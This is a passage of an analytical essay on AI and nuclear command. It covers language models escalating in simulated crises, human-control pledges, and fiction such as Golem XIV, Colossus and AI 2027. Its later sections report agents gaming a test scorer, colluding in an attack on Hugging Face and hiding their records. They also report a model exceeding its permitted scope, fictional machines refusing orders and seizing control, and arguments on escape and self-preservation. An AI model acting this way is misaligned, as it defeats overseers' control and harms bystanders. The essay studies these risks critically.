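The false alarms came from faulty equipment, misplaced data and sunlight. In his 1960 paper on automation, Norbert Wiener also warned about a military machine that works exactly as its makers intended.

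Wiener's example was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer. It scored each position by adding up features such as the number of pieces on each side, and it learned from experience how much weight to give each feature. After some practice it could beat Samuel. Wiener expected armed forces to train machines in a similar way to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Since nobody can practise nuclear war, the machines would have to learn from war games, and someone would have to write the rules for scoring them. If the rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, including the nation's survival. It might also act so fast that people would understand the danger too late to stop it.

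Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will of its own. Apart from the occasional malfunction, it produces only what people have put into it. Any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

Samuel was right that responsibility stays with the people who build and use the machine. But he did not answer Wiener's warning, because a machine with a badly chosen goal can do harm without having a will. Samuel's own checkers program showed that a person can write every rule and still fail to foresee the moves that result. His reply also fits today's AI less well than it fitted that program. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of text, including decades of writing about nuclear strategy, and nobody decides line by line what they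 should learn from it.

### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early experiment on how language models behave as national leaders, which Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for eight invented countries, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models produced a few violent or nuclear actions. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study of twelve newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning ability did not prevent this.

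Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated longer and more detailed crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one and told only that player.

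In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind for attacking armed forces. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a full-scale nuclear attack or went further. The models never chose any of the eight actions that meant giving something up, from a small concession to surrender, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its level of violence only a quarter of the time.

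All-out nuclear war happened three times. Payne writes that Gemini chose it once, and that simulated accidents turned two lesser nuclear actions by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. (Some of his footnotes describe those two as GPT-5.2's own choices, so the paper contradicts itself on this point.)

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its matches. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline alone may not have caused the change. If it did, a test without a deadline could fail to show how a model behaves in a missile alert.

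### Do the results depend on the game?

Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026). AI players handled a border crisis between two nuclear powers without going to war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. The players avoided escalation again when one side received extra tactical weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

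This is not a true replication, because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let the players describe their moves in their own words, while Payne's players picked from a list. They acknowledge that they can't tell which difference mattered. But their result fits Wiener's warning well, since the players became dangerous when given the goal of winning.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on single decisions instead of whole games. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, which offered five options, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. They chose a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

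These figures look much more reassuring than Payne's, partly because they count decisions rather than games. A small risk per decision adds up over a long crisis. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players making decisions each turn. If every decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would still include nuclear use. This doesn't explain all of Payne's 95 percent.

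Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave inconsistent answers. The researchers asked each question five times, and on 24 percent of the crisis questions a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 percent). This gap may partly reflect real differences in the two countries' policies.

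The language a model reasons in can change its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models one decision in a game where launching would always win and the opponent could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. But four models from other companies launched in at least 83 percent of runs in every language and scenario.

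| Study | Models | Size | Choices | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | Eight invented countries | 27 actions | Rare |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games, 329 turns | 30 actions | Tactical use in 95% of games |
| League and Dawson | Not named | Three versions, a few runs each | Players' own words | Only when one side had a set goal |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | 151 scenarios, about 380,000 answers | 5 options in a crisis | Under 2% of crisis answers |
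| Touchent | 9 | One decision, 30 runs per condition | Levels 0 to 10 | 0–100% of runs |

None of this shows what a government advised by AI would do. The models were playing games in which no one could die, and some of the instructions encouraged boldness. One of Payne's invented leaders had a reputation for being unpredictable. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so their results can't show whether officials would have been more careful. An armed force would also give a model different instructions, documents and tools. The results better support the narrower conclusion that a model's advice about nuclear weapons can be unreliable, because it can change with the goal, the deadline, the language or simply a second request.

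Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." He is more concerned that such systems already advise human strategists.

### What governments have promised

During the Cold War, American leaders promised a worried public that people would stay in charge (Hill and Gerras, 2024). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping applied this promise to AI when they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

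By July 2026 all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, had made some statement of this kind, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, promising human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, which would include at least some gathering and judging of intelligence. The US Congress wrote a narrower version into law for 2025, requiring human action when the armed forces carry out the president's decision. The Trump administration repeated the wider promise in May 2026.

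China's 2025 white paper calls for people to take "ultimate responsibility" for weapons. Russia says human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but it opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the law does not define it. Russia is right that the phrase is vague, but it also benefits from the vagueness. If Yarynich described Perimeter correctly, having officers in its bunker would probably satisfy most of these promises.

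The Pentagon's 2012 definition distinguishes a person "in the loop", who must select and approve each target, from one "on the loop", who can stop the machine but doesn't have to approve anything. The nuclear powers have not agreed on such definitions, and the Arms Control Association reports no active talks among the major ones about how to put the principle into practice. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which might have produced common wording, ended without consensus.

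Donald Trump and Xi discussed the matter again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions by AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". That agreement would cover more than nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

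### How a person can be in charge and decide nothing

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer in an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. A person was in the loop by the Pentagon's definition, but the crew had little to go on except the computer's classification.

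*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgement. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) warns that leaders under stress are vulnerable to it, and that AI systems sound confident even when they are wrong. He also fears that commanders will receive ready-made lists of options that leave out more creative solutions. Even if a president makes the final choice, the system that wrote the list has already shaped the decision. If models suggest nuclear threats as readily as they did for Jensen and colleagues, such threats may often be on the list.

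Fear of blame can also lead officers to defer to a machine. An officer can point to the system if he follows its recommendation and it proves mistaken, but he has to explain himself if he overrides a correct one.

The person in charge may also be nearly alone. In practically every nuclear-armed state, a single leader can order the use of nuclear weapons, according to a report from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020). Arms Control Today's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes exercises and real missile alerts in which key American advisers did not get the message in time. Sometimes none of them joined the call, which left the president with only the head of Strategic Command. An AI system that is always available would be very attractive in that situation.

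AI could still improve these decisions. It might spot a faulty sensor faster than a tired officer, or remind a president of an option everyone has overlooked. But much depends on how people use it. In June 1980 the officers saw that something was wrong because their screens disagreed. A system that combined all the reports into one assessment, such as a 97 percent chance of an attack, could hide such a disagreement. Officers would be better able to reject a false alarm if they could still see the separate reports and had time to compare them. Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give officers more time.

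## What if the machine does not serve the side that built it?

A bomb can explode by accident or be stolen, but it has no aims. An AI system that plans and acts might work towards a goal its owner did not choose. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that nuclear weapons are tools, while superintelligent systems would be agents pursuing their own objectives. Miotti wants governments to ban superintelligence and assumes that nobody could control it, which is still disputed. But the distinction is sound, and it means that a country could win a race in machine intelligence and find that the machine will not work for it, as the Pentagon does in the Foreword to *Golem XIV*.

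### How the Pentagon builds in loyalty

According to Lem's character Creve, the early computers behaved like insects, which follow their instincts and cannot question them. The later machines learn, so educating one is more like bringing up a child. A machine that learns can also revise what it was taught, but the builders want some things to stay fixed, including the national interest, the principles of the US Constitution and a command to conform to the President's decisions.

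The builders put these values into the machine's structure instead of teaching them as a moral code, much as evolution put basic urges into people. Creve's example is the sexual urge, which nobody can remove by an act of will.

Humans evolved a sex drive that leads them to reproduce, but monks take vows of celibacy and couples use contraception without losing that drive. A machine could likewise keep every value its builders gave it and still not behave as they expected. Those values can also conflict. If a president orders something unconstitutional, a machine built to respect both the Constitution and the President's decisions has to disregard one of them.

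In the story, Professor Eldon Patch warns that such a computer may cross an "axiological threshold" (axiology is the study of values) and question every principle its makers instilled. Officials ridicule and try to discredit him. Test results support their position. In 2019, a computer of "unimpeachable morals" called Ethor Bis resists every attempt to subvert it, and the first Golem follows a year later.

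Such tests are weak evidence if a machine can recognise them. Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. Suppose an inspector thinks a machine is 50 percent likely to be disloyal, and that a loyal machine would always pass the test while a disloyal one would pass 80 percent of the time. After a pass, the inspector should still put the chance of disloyalty at about 44 percent.

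The nearest nuclear equivalent to ensuring a machine's loyalty is the permissive action link, a coded lock that American engineers developed to hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. As Rendall and colleagues note, the United States even shared information about these locks with the Soviet Union, because neither country wanted the other to lose control of a bomb. The locks have to stop only people, such as thieves or rogue officers, while controls on an intelligent machine might also have to stop the machine itself from bypassing them.

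### Four ways to refuse

| Machine | Its job | What it does | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golem XII | Chief of the general staff in a crisis over Patagonia | Assesses a general's intelligence and refuses to work with him | The authorities dismantle it |
| Golem XIV | Drawing up annual plans for nuclear attack | Declares that American supremacy doesn't interest it | MIT receives it on permanent loan |
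| Honest Annie | Outperforming all the Golems | Stops responding after nine months of education | MIT receives it on permanent loan |
| Supermaster | The Army's own secret strategist | Tells a congressional hearing that universal disarmament is the best guarantee of peace | It is among the machines dismantled or badly damaged |

Golem XII objects to a particular officer, as an arrogant human chief of staff might, and the Army could have solved the problem by sending a different general. Golem XIV rejects the purpose of the whole program, even when its examiners threaten to dismantle it. Supermaster proposes another policy, and a general responds by trying to assault the machine.

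Honest Annie is the hardest case because it gives no reasons. Nobody can tell whether it disagrees with its builders, has broken down or is busy with something else. The FBI prepares to investigate the builders for sabotage. A government that depended on such a machine would not know whether to argue with it, repair it or fear it.

None of the four tries to take power. Creve says that Golem XIV has no interest in power and concludes that there is no danger of machines of this kind taking over humanity.

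### Can the highest intelligence be a slave?

At the inquiry, a witness named Professor Hyssen explains the failure by saying that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave. This conflates the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine escapes its makers' control with the claim that it loses interest in power. The story's mild ending, with a few philosophers at MIT, depends on both claims, because a machine that escaped control and still wanted power would be a much worse outcome.

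There is a serious argument that people could not control a far more intelligent machine. Rendall and colleagues compare the attempt to small children trying to control an adult, and point out that a superintelligence could copy itself to other computers or persuade people not to switch it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asked an audience in November 2026 how people could "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves", according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*.

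But being able to escape does not give a machine a reason to. A stronger chess program is no more likely than a weak one to give up chess. If obedience really were a machine's basic aim, more intelligence would make it better at obeying.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a reason why such a machine might stay loyal. An agent is more likely to achieve its present aims if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. He calls this *goal-content integrity*. A loyal machine would therefore protect its own loyalty, and Patch's threshold would be hard to cross. Bostrom allows that an agent might still change its aims, for instance to win the trust of others or because it had always wanted to become a different kind of agent.

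His argument applies only to the aims a machine actually has. Trainers reward behaviour, and Rendall and colleagues note that many aims can produce the same behaviour during training. If the builders accidentally gave a machine the wrong aims, it would have reason to protect those too. Hyssen's "cannot" is therefore too strong. A highly intelligent servant seems possible, but its builders would have to get its aims right before it could resist correction.

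### Does intelligence lead away from power?

Creve's comforting claim is harder to defend. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. By intelligence, he means skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. A machine could excel at all three and have no final goal except calculating the digits of pi.

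Golem XIV is possible if the thesis is true, but its makers were lucky. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, such as curiosity, contemplation and giving up material wealth. These are close to the values Lem gives his machine. Creve insists that almost all human motives are alien to Golem, yet it resembles a rather haughty professor.

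Some philosophers object that a very intelligent being would discover what is right and then want to do it. Bostrom offers several replies. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Even if Hume was wrong, a strong enough desire might outweigh the moral belief. A machine might also plan superbly but lack whatever other ability is needed to understand moral facts.

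Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Many people would call him irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning how to get what he wants.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal decision-maker that no real computer could run. But the possibility of such agents is little evidence of which ones engineers will build. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that Bostrom's replies to critics rely on final goals that could be made overwhelming and stable. Lem's Pentagon tries to install such a goal and fails. Bostrom also says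 that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal may be difficult in practice, so his thesis doesn't assure the builders that the machine will serve them.

His other main argument challenges Creve more directly. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some means, such as staying in existence, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any end, so agents with very different aims will tend to pursue them. A machine that wants only to think still needs electricity and computers, and could think more with more of them. It also has a reason to guard against anyone who might dismantle it. Someone in the Pentagon does order troops to dismantle Golem XIV and Honest Annie, and the machines survive only because the armed guards refuse to allow it.

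Even a machine with a modest goal may keep seeking more resources. Bostrom imagines one that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the machine would have no reason to stop if checking didn't interfere with any of its other goals.

Bostrom's argument is strongest for a machine that has no serious rivals and can get resources very easily. Golem XIV is housed in a building that other people own and guard, so trying to get more computers might provoke the attack it needed to avoid. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence on power-seeking AI in 2023. Rendall and colleagues quote her conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none.

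Golem XIV's statement that supremacy doesn't interest it is poor evidence that people are safe, because a machine that was planning to take power later might say the same thing. But such a machine would probably have pretended to obey when its examiners threatened it, since refusing could have ended its plans. Golem XIV refused, which suggests that it was being honest, at least about having no interest in the Pentagon's aims.

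### Would a moral machine leave people alone?

Some writers hope that superintelligence would pursue the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. Supermaster's call for disarmament looks like the kind of conclusion they have in mind. Rendall and colleagues call this idea contested, and add that a machine might recognise moral truths without acting on them.

Suppose they are right. An impartial machine would give a Russian life the same weight as an American one, so it would still be useless for guaranteeing American supremacy. It might also seek power. If it believed disarmament was the best way to keep the peace, and governments refused to disarm, it would have a moral reason to force them to. A machine with good values can therefore still harm people who disagree with it.

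Competition makes indifference like Golem's even less likely, because developers keep the systems that do the work and discard the rest. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests, and think states that don't put power first will lose influence to those that do. The Pentagon in the story also dismantles Golem XII and rejects Golem XIII at the factory because of a defect, but it makes the mistake of building Golem XIV before learning to select for eagerness to do the work.

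### Systems that exceeded their authority in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two of them from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

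Many of the agents had received impossible tasks because of a mistake in the test, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had set up no such check. Like the Americans during the missile gap, the agents put great effort into overcoming something that didn't exist.

Some agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one declined because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage from the report that a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. The same discussion includes criticism of OpenAI for placing restrictive terms on the investigators. Wijk and colleagues say the company could remove non-public information from their report. They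 also had to analyse more than a thousand very long records with AI tools that were often unreliable. They infer the agents' motive largely from what the agents wrote as they worked, which may not reveal everything that influenced them.

In late September, OpenAI shelved a new model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks, but worse at staying within the limits its users set and less reliable in explaining what it had done. OpenAI had made progress against what it calls "model laziness", in which a model stops before finishing a task. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to make a model push through obstacles and stay within its permitted scope.

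The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a similar weakness in simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, for example because it considered the action harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off during the tests, and the model may have known it was in a simulation.

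OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access. In November it released a successor, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that the next day the company disclosed that one of its agents had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. If so, this was a small case of the problem Lem's builders had, in which trying to make a machine more trustworthy had an effect nobody foresaw.

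### Why none of these is a refusal like Golem's

Unlike Golem XIV, which understands its task and rejects it, the agents in July appear to have accepted theirs. They broke the rules because the rules stood in the way of a good score. OpenAI called their actions a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. The agents resemble Norbert Wiener's machine, which wins on points at its owner's expense, much more than they resemble Golem. The closest thing to Golem's attitude in OpenAI's account is laziness, which the company regards as a fault and is trying to remove.

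Golem also refuses openly, while agents in July researched how to disguise their own records. The agent that declined to join them is a little more like Golem, but it was refusing to help other agents break the rules, and OpenAI presumably would have wanted it to refuse.

The first report of a United Nations scientific panel, published in September 2026, described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that standard, Golem XIV is only partly out of control, because its owners cannot direct it but could still switch it off. The July agents were working on a task that OpenAI had given them, but the company failed to constrain them and detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

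The incident gives Bostrom's argument some support. Access to another company's computers was useful to an agent whose only aim seems to have been to pass a test, and hundreds of agents acted on that. This is far from a general drive for power, though. OpenAI had asked the agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software, so breaking in was close to their assigned work.

### Who answers for a decision that nobody made?

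In Lem's story, the Attorney General wants to prosecute six members of the board that ran the program, together with its experts. The court finds no hostile act, because the machines' behaviour was the inevitable result of the evolution of artificial intelligence. This reasoning is too generous, because a person who ignores a good warning can be negligent without meaning any harm. Patch had warned the board what might happen, and officials tried to ruin his reputation instead of answering him.

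In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the general difficulty a *responsibility gap*. People are usually blamed for outcomes they chose or could have foreseen. No one at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, and the makers of a machine that learns may not be able to foresee what it will do. Nor can anyone usefully punish the machine.

People still bear some responsibility when a machine acts against their wishes, because they made many of the earlier decisions. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says that a company remains accountable when it uses an AI agent, since it selected the system, connected it to its computers and decided how much authority to give it. By the same reasoning, a commander who gives a machine control of a weapon is accountable for that choice, even if the machine later picks a target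 the commander would have spared.

Nuclear law offers a useful precedent for civilian AI. Under the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear power plant has to pay for nuclear damage whether or not it was at fault, with a few exceptions such as war. A similar rule for AI would settle who pays and give companies a reason to be careful even about behaviour they can't predict. But it would do little about a disaster so large that no company could pay for it.

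With nuclear weapons, a launch order normally comes from an identifiable leader, so it is clear who is responsible, although there might be no court left to try that person. If the Soviet Perimeter system had ever fired automatically, someone would still have chosen to switch it on, even though no one chose the moment of launch.

### Should a machine strategist obey?

A good democratic argument for obedience is that voters can remove a president but not a machine. A machine strategist that puts its own judgement above an elected government's is carrying out a kind of coup. Golem XII might be right about the general's intelligence, but nobody gave it the authority to decide who commands.

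Complete obedience is dangerous too. Dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and sometimes these people refuse. A machine that did whatever its ruler said would remove this protection. In Lem's story, the guards who stop the demolition disobey what seems to be an order from the Pentagon.

The American nuclear force faced this problem in 1973. Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force pulled him from training and later discharged him. His question was reasonable, but so was the Air Force's concern. If launch officers decide for themselves which orders are sane, an enemy may hope they will do nothing.

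A machine strategist with a conscience would weaken deterrence. If it considered only the consequences, it might refuse to kill millions more people in retaliation, and an enemy that expected this would have less to fear from attacking. An obedient machine makes the threat of retaliation more credible, but it would also carry out an order based on a false alarm.

One compromise is to let a machine refuse openly but never act on its own. It could decline to plan an attack and explain why, and its owners could then overrule it by doing the planning themselves. Golem XIV more or less behaves this way. The July agents instead carried on with their task, and exceeded their authority in order to do so. The compromise works less well when time is short, because a refusal during a missile alert can determine the outcome before the owners are able to take over.

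### May racers put everyone else at risk?

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died that September. The United States later paid Japan $2 million without accepting legal liability. The islanders and the fishermen had not agreed to take part in the arms race and had nothing to gain from it.

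Hugging Face was in a similar position, on a far smaller scale, in July 2026, when it became part of an OpenAI test that it "likely never agreed to invigilate", as Hindustan Times puts it. If superintelligence could endanger everyone, there would be far more bystanders. Nearly four out of five people at risk would live outside the United States and China, which together have only about 21 percent of the world's population. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare racing under these conditions to "global Russian roulette", although a player of ordinary Russian roulette risks only his own life.

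Lack of consent alone can't be decisive. Drivers and airlines put strangers at risk every day, and nobody could ask eight billion people to approve each new technology. People tolerate these risks partly because they are small, and because those exposed share the benefits and have some say in the rules. Bystanders to an AI race could receive large benefits, such as new medicines, but they have very little say over how fast American or Chinese companies move.

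Racers can also claim self-defence if a rival would otherwise build the same technology with less care. This argument is much stronger if the rival really is racing, which is doubtful in China's case. Even a real threat doesn't justify unlimited danger to third parties, just as being attacked doesn't justify firing into a crowd.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the interests of racers and bystanders can differ widely. In the earlier example, a country with an enmity of 0.5 should race against a cautious rival if its own AI has less than about a 19 percent chance of causing a disaster. Someone in Brazil who doesn't care which country wins has an enmity of zero. With the other figures unchanged, that person gains nothing from the race and should reject any added risk.

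## What can satire and speculative writing show about mechanised decisions?

Nobody has seen an automatic deterrent destroy the world or two superintelligent machines negotiate, so much of the thinking about such events has come from novelists and film-makers. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote, "Accidental war should not be left to novelists," though he admitted that for the time being it was. A story can still be useful if read as an argument. The author works out what would follow from premises about people and machines, and a reader can ask which premise is doubtful.

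### A deterrent that nobody knows about

In Kubrick, Southern and George's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), General Jack D. Ripper of the US Air Force goes mad and sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has a doomsday machine. If a nuclear bomb explodes on Soviet territory, or if anyone tries to disconnect the machine, a computer will set off buried bombs whose fallout will make the earth's surface uninhabitable for 93 years.

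In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the president's adviser explains why a country would build a machine that retaliates automatically. A human leader might lose his nerve and not retaliate, but a machine that "rules out human meddling" will always carry out the threat. The threat can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about the machine, however, and the Soviet premier has kept it secret because he loves surprises and plans to announce it on Monday.

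Suppose an enemy leader would gain G by attacking and lose L if the machine went off, and believes with probability p that the machine exists. He will hold back if pL is greater than G. Keeping the machine secret keeps p close to zero, so it hardly deters anyone even though it can still destroy the world.

Announcing the machine might not have stopped Ripper, who thinks communists are weakening Americans by putting fluoride in their water. He can order the attack because of Plan R, which lets a senior officer retaliate if a Soviet strike has killed everyone above him. Plan R and the Soviet machine both serve a sensible purpose, which is to let a country retaliate after its leaders are dead, but together they let one officer destroy the world. An American president who knew about the machine would have had a strong reason to cancel Plan R, which may be the best argument for announcing the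 machine.

Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* grew out of *Red Alert*, Peter George's serious 1958 thriller about an attack by bombers, but by the early 1960s missiles were replacing bombers. Marginal Revolution's *Schelling and Kubrick* (2005) recounts how Schelling and two other strategists spent an afternoon and evening with Kubrick and George looking for a believable way to start the war. "We had a hell of a time getting that damn war started," Schelling recalled. The group decided that it would take somebody crazy in the Air Force.

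The three experts missed ways a war could start without a madman, so their failure to find one might reassure viewers more than it should. In 1979 and 1980, a misplaced exercise and a faulty chip caused false alarms at American command posts, although everyone involved was sane.

### Kahn's case against his own machine

Kubrick took the doomsday machine and some sentences from Herman Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher*, the two men met and got on well, and Kahn jokingly asked for a royalty. The film's "Bland corporation", which studied the machine for Strangelove, mocks RAND, where Kahn worked. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), a magazine's reprint of the passage, shows that Kahn invented the machine in order to reject it, though critics have often treated him as its advocate.

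Kahn imagined that for $10 billion the United States could build a device able to kill everyone on earth, bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer with hundreds of sensors. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the device would go off. Kahn wanted a deterrent to have six qualities, which the Hudson Institute lists as frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. His machine has the first four in abundance. Time's *Science* reported that, according to the physicist W. H. Clark, both superpowers could already build, simply and inexpensively, bombs that came close to such a device.

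Kahn objected that the machine allows too little control. If deterrence ever broke down, it would kill too many people, and it "kills them too automatically". Even a very reliable machine would not be worth the risk. If it had one chance in 1,000 each year of going off by mistake, the chance of that happening within 50 years would be about 5 percent. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own, and two such machines would raise the chance to about 10 percent.

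His threshold of five bombs would have saved the world in the film, where only one bomber gets through. But an enemy who knew the threshold might think it safe to use four.

Kahn then imagined a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", with a computer that follows world affairs. The United States would publish a list of everything the Soviet Union must not do and threaten to blow up the world after any violation. The Soviet Union would hurry to publish its own list, and the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine. The scenario shows that automatic threats work best when only one country makes them, because two countries may commit themselves to demands that cannot both be met.

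Kahn was confident that neither superpower would build a Doomsday Machine, since both had too much to lose. He had worried that "some colonel" would write an official requirement for one, but found that practically everyone rejected the idea. He was less confident about the Homicide Pact Machine, his term for an arrangement in which any failure of deterrence automatically leads each side to destroy the other. He wrote that it was dangerous because people had stopped finding it bizarre. His worry proved justified when the Soviet designers of Perimeter later considered a fully automatic version.

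The Washington Examiner's *Thinking Big* calls the subtext of *Dr. Strangelove* "pure Herman Kahn". That is true of the doomsday machine, but the film rejects Kahn's remedy. Kahn wanted governments to have intermediate options between surrender and the end of the world, including ways to fight and survive a limited nuclear war. Kubrick thought this absurd too. At the end of the film, Strangelove proposes sheltering several hundred thousand people in mines, and a general immediately warns of a "mineshaft gap". The satire works because the general still assumes, as in the missile gap, that the Americans must have more of whatever the Russians have, even when there is almost nothing left to defend.

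### Two machines that strike a bargain

In *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, the American government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles. The builders seal it off so that no enemy can tamper with it. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian, and the two ask for a connection. They begin with simple mathematics and quickly move beyond anything their makers can follow. When the governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles until they get it back, and then take charge of the world together.

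Jones's reasoning is good if both machines have the task of preventing war, because another computer is then a better partner than a government that might start a war. The seal is the cleverest part, because it protects against the owners as well as the enemy. The doubtful premise is that the two machines have the same goal. If their builders had told one to guarantee American supremacy and the other to guarantee Soviet supremacy, they would still have been rivals.

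In the Foreword to *Golem XIV*, Lem's invented sociologist Lickey fears a pact between the two superpowers' machines, which he calls an "electronic duumvirate", meaning rule by two. Lem published this seven years after *Colossus*, and no such pact forms in his story.

The idea appears again in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. An American company and a Chinese one each build a superintelligent system that is not loyal to its makers. In one of the two endings, the systems negotiate what people take for a peace treaty and design a joint successor, Consensus-1, whose aims are a compromise between their own. People have no real part in the deal, and Consensus-1 kills them in 2030.

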